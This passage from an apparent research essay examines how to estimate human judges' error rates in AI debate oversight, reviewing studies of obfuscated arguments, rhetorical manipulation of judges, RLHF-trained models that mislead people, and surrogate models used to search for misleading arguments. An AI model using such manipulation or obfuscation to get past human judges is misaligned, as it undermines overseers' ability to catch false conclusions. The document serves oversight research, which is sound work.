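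Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

Obfuscated arguments also make it harder to define a judge error. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and a judge checks 100 steps at random without making any mistakes. The judge has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and otherwise sees only correct steps and accepts a false conclusion. The judge's error rate is therefore zero if a study scores verdicts on individual steps, but 90% if it scores final answers. A researcher estimating ε has to decide which of these rates the protocol's guarantee depends on. A low ε for individual steps doesn't protect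 against false conclusions if the debaters can't direct the judge to the flawed step.

It is unclear how common this failure would be, because Barnes and Christiano drew on their own debates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They still considered it serious enough to doubt that debate can verify very large arguments. Later protocols, including one by Li and colleagues, try to deal with it.

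The error rate also depends on who judges. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from online workers, partly because the workers seemed inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could reason well but didn't already know the answers. Any estimate of ε from such a group applies to people who would pass the same screening.

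### Judging with and without an opponent

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge hadn't, and could show the judge short, verified quotations from it. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

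Judges made errors in 16% of debates and 26% of consultancies. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. Judges had only a weak incentive to hurry, since each extra round lowered their score by about as much as they would gain by raising their probability for the correct answer from 80% to 83%. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months into the data collection. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate and consultancy gave similar results.

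The 26% error rate depends heavily on the researchers' decision to make half of the advisers dishonest. If judges always believed the honest advisers, the dishonest ones fooled them 52% of the time. With one dishonest adviser in 1,000, the same judges would have an error rate of about 0.05% if they behaved the same way. The 26% and 0.05% figures are equally correct, because they are averages of the same e(x) over different distributions.

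*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters on similar questions. People who read a debate were wrong 12% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models without an opponent and found that persuasiveness had the opposite effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people with limited time accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. The presence of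 an opponent could explain why Khan and colleagues found the reverse, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) also found a benefit from debate, but judges still made many errors. It reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known topics in science and technology. In the main debate condition, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among participants who talked with a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The final nine-point difference between the debate and single-adviser conditions could also be due to chance, because each experiment had only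 about 100 people.

Starting accuracy was low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, so that they could measure both corrections and new mistakes. The 42% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people err on questions they ordinarily meet.

Confidence helped to separate good judgments from bad ones, but not enough for work on rare errors. About 28% of verdicts came from people who were at least 85% confident, and a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. Small groups that voted after reading the debate were wrong 37.5% of the time, or 34.7% when the votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate made almost no difference. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

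### Rhetorical manipulation in detective debates

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of manipulation in debate. They took four short detective stories with known culprits and had language models argue over who was guilty. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most suspected. Both sides presented facts, made their arguments, and then replied to each other. The judges saw the debate but not the story.

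The researchers rewrote one side of each debate in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the speaker kept returning to a fact from the opening.
- **Verbosity:** the speaker added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker used one of seven common types of faulty reasoning.
- **Jargon:** the speaker described ordinary evidence in technical or legal language.

They applied each intervention to one side at a time and wrote two versions for each side. Each of the four stories therefore had one unaltered debate and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates.

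Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. They sided with the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the side using manipulation was half this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual types of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and there was no evidence that they differed from one another. Only about 75 people saw each type, so the study was too small to show which types work.

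The manipulation sometimes helped the correct side, so a shift towards the manipulated side does not measure the error rate. Participants were wrong 48% of the time in manipulated debates and 49% of the time in unaltered ones. The published totals imply that they were wrong about 40% of the time when the manipulation supported the true accusation and about 57% when it supported the false one. Only the 57% figure describes successful deception, and it is eight points above the rate for unaltered debates.

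The effect also depended on which speaker was manipulative. In unaltered debates, 70.8% of participants sided with the first speaker. This share fell by 21 percentage points when the second speaker was manipulative, but it didn't rise when the first speaker was. The 70.8% figure is imprecise because only 72 people judged unaltered debates.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but each story used only one order. Among participants who explained their decisions, 72% and 66% were right in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% were right in the other two. The latter two stories may have been harder, and a study with only two stories for each order can't separate the two explanations.

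When Liu and colleagues rewrote one speaker's words to be manipulative, they left the opponent's words unchanged to keep everything else constant. Nobody in the debate could therefore point out that the speaker had committed a fallacy or used jargon to hide a weak point, although debate is supposed to work by letting the opponent do this. The experiment measures how judges respond to unchallenged manipulation, and the effect might be smaller if opponents could respond.

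Judges rarely noticed the manipulation. In manipulated debates, 55% reported some biased debating behaviour, but so did 49% in unaltered debates. Only 30% could identify the manipulated side. Those who could chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%), but were no more accurate, because the manipulated side was right about half the time. The 107 most confident participants were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that confident judges were more reliable. Researchers who plan to use judges' confidence to find errors should first check that it predicts errors on the arguments they are studying.

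The participants' explanations are a better clue to where errors occur. In a story about a stolen necklace, heel marks in the carpet point to the thief, but an innocent colonel has a suit with large pockets. Of those who relied on physical evidence, 85% chose correctly, compared with 25% of the others, many of whom were drawn to the pockets. A researcher could group stories in which the innocent suspect had an obvious opportunity into a stratum and test whether this feature misleads people in other stories too. The briefcase story, in which only 29% of those who gave reasons were right, looks like systematic error.

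### From a success rate to an error rate

| Study | Condition | Judges' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Single human adviser | 26% |
| | Debate between people | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | No debate | 40% |
| | Debate between language models | 12% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single AI adviser | 51% |
| | Debate between language models | 42% |
| Liu and colleagues | Unaltered debate | 49% |
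| | Manipulation supports the right answer | 40% |
| | Manipulation supports the wrong answer | 57% |

These results show that people misjudge debates and that an argument's style can change their verdicts. They don't give ε for any distribution that a developer would care about, because the researchers chose difficult material. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong under time pressure, and Liu and colleagues chose the most suspicious innocent person in each story. Difficult material is sensible for comparing two conditions, since differences are easier to detect if judges err often, but it makes the error rate depend on how hard the researchers made the task.

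Liu and colleagues also screened every manipulated debate with six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest until they passed. Whether or not these models resemble human judges, the 8.6-point shift applies only to debates that passed the screen, and nobody knows how people would have responded to the discarded ones.

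Such a screen can raise the observed error rate far above the true rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 debates contain a trick that fools half of all judges, and judges never err on the rest. The true error rate is then 0.5%. Suppose also that the screen passes 80 of the 100 misleading debates and, by mistake, 99 of the others. Judges who see only these 179 debates will be wrong about 22% of the time, 45 times the true rate.

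If the researcher has recorded that 179 of the 10,000 debates passed, they can multiply that fraction by the 22% to find that the debates that passed contribute 0.4 percentage points to ε. The missing 0.1 points come from the 20 misleading debates that the screen rejected. To estimate that part, the researcher would also have to show people a random sample of the rejected debates, using the screen to divide debates into strata rather than to discard them. Even then, 500 judgments of rejected debates would have a 60% chance of containing no errors.

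This correction isn't available for most red-teaming, including OpenAI's debates, because the successful arguments don't come from a pool of known size.

It is also unclear how these effects would carry over to judges who rarely err. In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted, manipulation multiplies the odds of choosing a side by 1.44. Near an error rate of 50%, this is roughly the same as adding 8.6 percentage points. But for a judge with an error rate of 0.1%, multiplying the odds gives 0.14%, while adding 8.6 points gives 8.7%, about 60 times as high. Nobody has tested manipulation on judges accurate enough to show which prediction is closer.

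Researchers also don't need rare-event methods at the error rates in the table. When judges err 42% of the time, about 140 random judgments are enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%. Researchers studying rare errors can still use these studies to identify possible causes, such as ambiguous terms, long chains of claims and plausible but irrelevant clues, provided that careful judges are vulnerable to the same things.

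## Can a model of the judge carry out the search?

A researcher can't tell from a list of likely causes of error which of 100,000 arguments will mislead people. Having people judge them all would cost about $450,000, and a search that improves an argument by trial and error needs a new verdict after every change. A surrogate judge can supply those verdicts at little cost, and people then check a sample of the results.

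### The two stages

The first stage is a search with the surrogate, and the second is a study with people:

1. People judge a set of arguments, and the researcher trains a model to predict their verdicts.
2. Debaters produce a large pool of arguments from the target distribution, on questions with reference answers. The surrogate gives each argument a score s(x), the predicted chance that a person will choose the wrong answer. The researcher flags the arguments with the highest scores.
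3. New judges read a random sample of the flagged arguments, mixed with a random sample of those the surrogate passed over. Nobody tells them which is which.
4. The researcher combines the two groups' error rates as in any stratified sample.

The study needs the sample of cases that the surrogate passed over to count the errors that the surrogate missed. The same is true for the debates that Liu and colleagues screened with six language models.

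Even training the surrogate is difficult, because at ε = 0.1%, 3,000 ordinary verdicts include about three errors, too few to learn from. As with the predictors for importance sampling, the researcher would have to train it on verdicts about harder arguments or from less careful judges, and hope that careful judges err on the same kinds of arguments.

A researcher could also let an algorithm rewrite arguments until they score high. This may find more misleading arguments than the pool contains, but like arguments that a red team invents, they have no importance weight and can't contribute to the estimate.

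### What the surrogate has to get right

The surrogate only has to rank arguments by how likely they are to mislead people. Its scores don't have to match the human error rate, because the same arguments still rank highest if every score is ten times too high.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of a surrogate. A model that always predicts the correct verdict would match 99.9% of the verdicts of a judge with ε = 0.1%, but it would never find an error. Skill at the task isn't enough either, because a model can recognise every fallacy without having learned which ones people overlook.

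A surrogate can rank arguments well in one domain and badly in another. Suppose a pool of 100,000 arguments contains 100 that always mislead people, and people never err on the rest, so ε = 0.1%. Some of the 100 misuse statistics, and the others use a word in two senses. The surrogate flags 1,000 arguments, including 90% of those that misuse statistics but only 10% of those that use a word in two senses. People then judge all 1,000.

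| Misleading arguments in the pool | Found | Missed | Error rate from flagged arguments alone | Best possible saving over uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 statistics, 10 wording | 81 + 1 | 18 | 0.082% | 3.9× |
| 50 statistics, 50 wording | 45 + 5 | 50 | 0.050% | 1.7× |
| 10 statistics, 90 wording | 9 + 9 | 82 | 0.018% | 1.1× |

The last column gives the savings if the researcher also samples the passed-over arguments and divides the judgments optimally between the two groups.

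The search also gives inaccurate results about what causes people's errors. With 50 misleading arguments of each kind, statistics appear to cause nine times as many errors as wording, but the two appear to cause equally many when 10 of the arguments use statistics and 90 use wording.

The sample of passed-over arguments can correct this, but it has to be large. In the 50–50 case, the surrogate passes over 99,000 arguments, of which 50 are misleading. A random sample of 2,000 has a 36% chance of including none of the 50. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample needs about 5,900 judgments.

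The researcher also can't rely on the surrogate's catch rate on known failures if those all involve statistics. That rate would be 90%, which would not reveal the problem with wording. A fair test needs human errors that someone found without the surrogate's help.

### Adversaries trained on a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) searched against a model of people's choices and then tested the results on people, although their tasks were much simpler than judging a debate. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, to predict people's choices in the ordinary version of a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to steer the network's choices. Some training runs lasted up to a million iterations, which would not have been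 feasible with people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary decided beforehand which squares would give a reward on each trial. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to place the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't see them.

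The surrogate was trained on data from 484 people. The adversary obtained the target choice 76.4% of the time against the surrogate and 70% of the time against 157 new people. Measured from an even split of 50%, about three quarters of the effect carried over to the new people.

An adversary trained on the wrong model did much worse. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. It got Q-learning to make the target choice 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. They did not try this adversary on people, but the drop suggests that a plausible model of human judgment isn't enough, and that the surrogate should learn from human verdicts.

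Another of their tasks is closer to rare judge error because people were usually right. They had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols. Average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials (2.7% to 3.3%). The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the search found a real weakness in fairly careful people, but the effect was small.

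Dezfouli and colleagues also warn about covariate shift, in which an adversary pushes the surrogate into situations that its training data didn't cover, where its predictions may be poor. They kept their networks small to limit this, and suggest retraining the surrogate on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the search. For a judge study, the retraining data should include errors from the passed-over sample. A surrogate retrained only on errors from its own searches would get better at predicting errors involving statistics but would still miss those involving wording.

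*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper on similar tasks, replaced the surrogate with a network of four units, small enough to analyse. The paper concludes that the adversaries reshape the whole pattern of a person's decisions instead of manipulating single trials. Such an analysis could help a researcher understand why a judge fails, although a network that small couldn't read arguments.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closer to debate by working with text. In some of its tasks, people saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation for it, then decided whether a sentence was toxic or biased. The researchers trained models to predict these decisions and used them to alter the explanations. The altered explanations moved new participants towards the decisions the researchers had chosen, and people often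 noticed nothing odd. Each model's average accuracy was only somewhat above 65%, so a surrogate can find effective manipulations without predicting individuals well.

These experiments test whether inputs that cause errors in the surrogate also cause errors in people. None measures what share of all human errors the surrogate would find, and an estimate of ε depends on that share.

### Images built to fool neural networks

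Researchers have also tested whether images that fool neural networks fool people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people images that a network had misclassified, many of them abstract patterns. Each person saw the network's label and a label from another image, and guessed which one the network had assigned. Across eight experiments with different kinds of image, people could anticipate the network's labels.

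The wrong label in this test came at random from the other images, which may have made it easy to rule out. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, offered more tempting alternatives. For an image with a fluorescent orange curve, which the network had called a volcano, people could also choose a lighter, a missile or a table lamp, all of which share that feature. A later paper summarises their conclusion as weak agreement between people and networks that depends on the images and the design of the experiment. Similarly, in a judge study, a surrogate might predict human errors well when the wrong answer is implausible and badly when it is tempting.

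*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested changes so slight that they look like noise. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two versions of one photograph and, with no time limit, picked the version that looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the version that the networks favoured only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, although changes like these often reverse a network's answer. The images that swayed people more also tended to have a stronger effect on a network that had not been used to make them. This is encouraging for a surrogate, which mainly needs to rank inputs by their effect on the judge.

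A search can also exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four classifiers trained to resist small manipulations. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

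Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images made with it, but the design largely guarantees this, because two classifiers that always disagree must average 50%. The results for 17 other classifiers are more informative. On average, these classifiers matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for two people judging the same image. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers' above-chance agreement with people was a little over half of people's above-chance agreement with each other.

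A researcher could use this method to choose between two surrogates by finding arguments on which they make opposite predictions and asking people to judge those arguments. Each verdict would be evidence against one of the surrogates.

All of these searches start from inputs that the network gets wrong. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) instead alters photographs until they look like coloured noise to people, while the network still assigns the original label with nearly full confidence. A search for the network's mistakes would miss all of these images. The paper's test with people is only a pilot with five participants, but the images show how a surrogate can remain correct on inputs that people cannot recognise.

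### Models and people as judges of arguments

The easiest surrogate to obtain is an existing language model told to judge the debate, but such models start with different knowledge than human judges. Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates from the same set. Before reading a debate, five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time, more than twice as often as the people. About half of the people started with a false belief.

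The debates made people more accurate. They also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers then tried to imitate misinformed people by instructing models to hold a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, whereas among people, debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed.

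Models and people may also disagree about which arguments are persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four language models argue both sides of 15 court cases on which the original judges had disagreed. Models acting as judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o last. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when chance would predict 90, so their judgments are a very noisy standard. They were also predicting what would persuade a judge, not deciding the cases themselves.

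Model judges also differ from one another. When one side made more separate points than the other, Qwen3-8B chose that side up to 59% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro as little as 43% of the time. A search would therefore tend to flag long lists of points if it used Qwen and short ones if it used Gemini.

Groups of models are also more cooperative and more alike than groups of people, according to *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025). If an argument misleads one human reader in 20, a panel of similar models may judge it correctly every time and give it a score of zero.

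For these reasons, a model trained on human verdicts seems a better candidate than an untrained one, and the researcher should test it separately in each domain.

### Confidence as a score for splitting

A surrogate's score can also guide multilevel splitting, which requires a measure of how close an argument came to causing an error. The judge's own confidence might serve as that measure too, though this is a proposal and not an established method.

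After each round of a debate, the judge would state a probability for each of the two answers. The researcher, who knows the correct answer, records the judge's probability for it as c. The verdict is an error if c ends below 50%. The researcher makes more copies of the unfinished debates in which c has fallen furthest, and the debaters continue each copy differently.

Language models can resume a debate from a saved transcript, but a person who has read one continuation can't forget it before reading the next. Each continuation therefore needs a new judge, who has to read the debate from the beginning. Stating a probability after every round might change a judge's final verdict, so the study would need a comparison group of judges who give only a verdict.

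Calibration data are limited. Carro and colleagues asked for confidence before and after the debate, but not between rounds. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts and 74.0% among people who were at least 75% confident, but hardly any higher among those with even more confidence. Their figures imply that about 18% of errors came from people at least 85% confident. A single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Judges who err on one argument in a thousand might report nearly full confidence almost every time, which would leave little variation in confidence to rank by.

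If a judge ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer, c is 5% and the researcher records an error, so the judge's confidence is not a problem in itself. Splitting fails when judges stay confident in the correct answer until the last round and then change their minds, because nothing beforehand marks those debates as worth copying.

Suppose ε = 0.1% and judges show doubt before the last round in 10% of debates. Half of all errors occur in these debates, and the other half occur in the remaining 90%, where judges show no earlier doubt. A researcher collects 1,000 final verdicts, 900 on continuations of the doubtful debates and 100 on the rest. In about 95% of such studies, none of the 100 verdicts is an error, and the estimated error rate averages 0.05%, half the true value. In the other 5%, a single error among those 100 verdicts adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate, nine times the true rate.

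A surrogate could predict c after each round, so people would have to judge only finished debates. This would remove most of the human judging, but the search would have no early sign of any error that the surrogate can't predict.

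## Do judges behave differently when hard cases are common?

Red-teaming, stratification and surrogate searches all show judges more misleading arguments than they would normally see. Importance weights correct for this oversampling, but not for any change it causes in how judges behave. For example, a judge who has just read ten misleading arguments may read the next one differently than if those ten had been sound.

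### What reweighting can't correct

Up to now, e(x) has been a fixed property of argument x. If verdicts also depend on the mix of arguments a judge sees, there are two error probabilities to keep apart. Let e(x; p) be the probability that a judge errs on x while working through ordinary arguments, and e(x; q) the probability while working through the study's arguments. The researcher wants

ε = Σ p(x) · e(x; p),

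but the weighted estimate has the expected value

Σ p(x) · e(x; q).

The weights cancel q as a sampling distribution, but the judges still read their arguments in a mix set by q. This leaves a bias of

Σ p(x) · [e(x; q) − e(x; p)],

which does not shrink as the study grows. Two groups of judges could behave identically under q and differently under p. A study that draws only from q would yield the same data for both, so no reweighting of those data could tell them apart.

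In the earlier two-group example, judges err on 8% of the suspect 1% of arguments and on 0.02% of the rest. Suppose a study with many suspect arguments makes judges warier, so that they err on only 3% of the suspect ones. The weighted estimate then averages 0.05%, half the true rate of 0.1%. But wary judges may also reject sound arguments more often. If this raises their error rate on the other arguments from 0.02% to 0.07%, the two changes cancel and the estimate matches the true rate by chance.

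It helps to separate misses, where a judge accepts a misleading argument, from false alarms, where a judge rejects a sound one.

### Rare targets in visual search

Most of the evidence comes from people looking for objects in pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

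Psychologists describe such results with two numbers from signal detection theory. If H is the share of targets that people detect and F is the share of target-free pictures on which they raise a false alarm, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well people can tell the two kinds of picture apart. The second, c, measures how much evidence they require before they report a target.

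*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared 40% to 60% of the time with one where they appeared 1% to 30% of the time. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

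The true shift is probably smaller than the meta-analysis estimated. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign that journals favor striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare-target conditions had target rates between 2% and 5%, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about rates near 0.1%.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, did reach such rates, using data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The frequency of each type of item seems to matter, not just the overall frequency of targets. So a judge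 who often sees misused statistics may still miss a word used in two senses.

### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists do a version of this task as part of their job. Reader studies, which test how well they interpret images, usually include a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see, because otherwise almost every image would show none. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this higher proportion changes the results.

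Researchers gave fictitious names and records to 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without cancer, then inserted them into a hospital breast screening service's normal workload over nine months. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. The insertions raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms over the same period. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session.

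| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms isn't. The last two rows are calculated from the first two. They show the expected shift in threshold. They also show that radiologists were somewhat worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, although 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure of this.

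In a screening population with 0.3% cancers, radiologists would be wrong about 20% of the time at the clinic's error rates and 27% at the laboratory's. The laboratory session would understate missed cancers by more than half but overstate the total error rate, because nearly all errors are false alarms. An estimate of ε that combines misses and false alarms can hide large changes in both.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Varying only the share of cancers isn't possible, because radiologists in the clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with cancer in only 1% of cases would require thousands of healthy cases.

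Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists reading the same mammograms performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory and varied less from one another. A laboratory study can therefore also make radiologists look worse than they are.

In earlier work done only in the laboratory, Gur's group found little effect of prevalence. The group planned to vary the share of abnormal cases from about 33% down to about 2%, according to its grant record on Grantome. Evans and colleagues' summary of the 2003 results says that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. This area would stay the same if readers became equally less suspicious of every case, even though many of their yes-or-no decisions would change.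 A later reanalysis of the data found that confidence ratings shifted with prevalence. A debate judge has to give a verdict, so a shift in threshold matters even if the ranking of arguments stays the same.

A reader's expectations can also differ from the actual mix of cases. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest images, 15 of which were abnormal, twice. Before most readings, the researchers told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormalities. According to *Radiology*, a Health Imaging news report on the study, these expectations did not affect accuracy. But even the lowest figure was nearly a third of the images, so the result doesn't show how radiologists would read if they expected almost no abnormalities.

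### When rarity makes people see more

In some tasks the effect is reversed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to classify dots as blue or not blue, then made blue dots rarer. People began to say that purplish dots they had previously rejected were blue. Neither warnings nor instructions and payment to stay consistent stopped this. In the experiment closest to a study with added hard cases, the researchers made blue dots more common instead, and people became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue.

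In another of their experiments, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies, averaging about 25 words. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. Proposals counted as ethical if other people had rated them highly, so the experiment shows a shift in standards but can't show which verdicts were errors.

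Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback explains why the two lines of research disagree. Their 51 participants judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, once with feedback after every answer and once without. They called fewer dots blue with feedback, as in visual search, and more without it. The researchers suggest that with feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter, while without feedback, they notice only that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often.

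The widening may be less general than the narrowing. In several search tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, removing feedback eliminated the shift but did not reverse it. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor point out that the widening appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small recurrent network on a similar sequence, and it favoured the category that had become common. Although the training labels came from a fixed rule rather than human choices, the result is a reason to check whether a surrogate judge reproduces any shift that people show.

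### Fingerprint examiners and close non-matches

Fingerprint examiners sometimes compare close non-matches, which are very similar prints from different people. In *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, Koehler and Liu (2020) studied how often experts wrongly declare a match in such cases. They used a compulsory test that included two of these pairs and was taken by 125 agencies. According to Duke Law's abstract of the paper, 17 of 107 answers on one pair were false matches (15.9%), as were 27 of 96 on the other (28.1%).

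These rates are high mainly because the pairs are hard, and weights can correct for that. If such pairs made up one comparison in 500, a 22% error rate on them would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. Weighting can't determine whether the agencies were more careful than usual because they were taking a test, which is a question about e(x; q).

Comparing results for the same pair across studies gives a rough check on how stable e(x) is. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reports that two earlier studies had used one of Koehler and Liu's pairs. In those studies, 11 of 124 examiners (9%) and 3 of 29 (10%) made a false match, compared with 15.9% in the compulsory test. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a rate that nearly doubled between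 settings.

### In which direction each mechanism pushes

When a study includes more misleading arguments than usual, judges might change their threshold, pay more attention, learn to recognise a trick after seeing it repeatedly, or realise that someone is testing them. The table shows how each of these would affect the study.

| Change in the judge | Estimated rate of misses | Estimated rate of false alarms |
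|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with feedback | Too low | Too high |
| Threshold, without feedback | Too high, or unaffected | Too low, or unaffected |
| More attention | Too low | Probably too low |
| Learning a trick | Too low | Too high if judges start to see it everywhere |
| Awareness of a test | Uncertain | Uncertain |

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses in attention. Telling judges to be more suspicious therefore won't help if they have stopped reading closely.

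Learning can bias a study substantially even if no judge changes their threshold. Suppose a trick fools 40% of people the first time they see it and 10% after that. A judge who sees it ten times in a study will be wrong 13% of the time on average. In ordinary work, where judges are almost always seeing the trick for the first time, the rate would be close to 40%. Researchers can check for this by recording the order of the arguments and comparing error rates on first and later encounters.

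Judges who know they are being tested could be more careful, or less careful if they feel that nothing depends on their answers. The disagreement between Evans and colleagues and Gur and colleagues is consistent with either possibility.

### How far visual search resembles judging arguments

Nobody seems to have varied the share of misleading arguments shown to debate judges. UK AISI lists a closely related problem as open. Someone auditing an AI system's work may see material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure. This task resembles baggage screening because the auditor has to find the problem alone.

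In a debate, the opponent does much of the searching and points to the alleged flaw, so the judge is less likely to miss it by giving up too soon. Giving up too soon is one cause of misses in visual search. A debate judge also cannot answer "nothing here", because one side has to win. The nearest equivalent is habitually choosing the answer that looks more plausible at first. If that answer is nearly always right, a judge may come to demand too much from the debater arguing against it.

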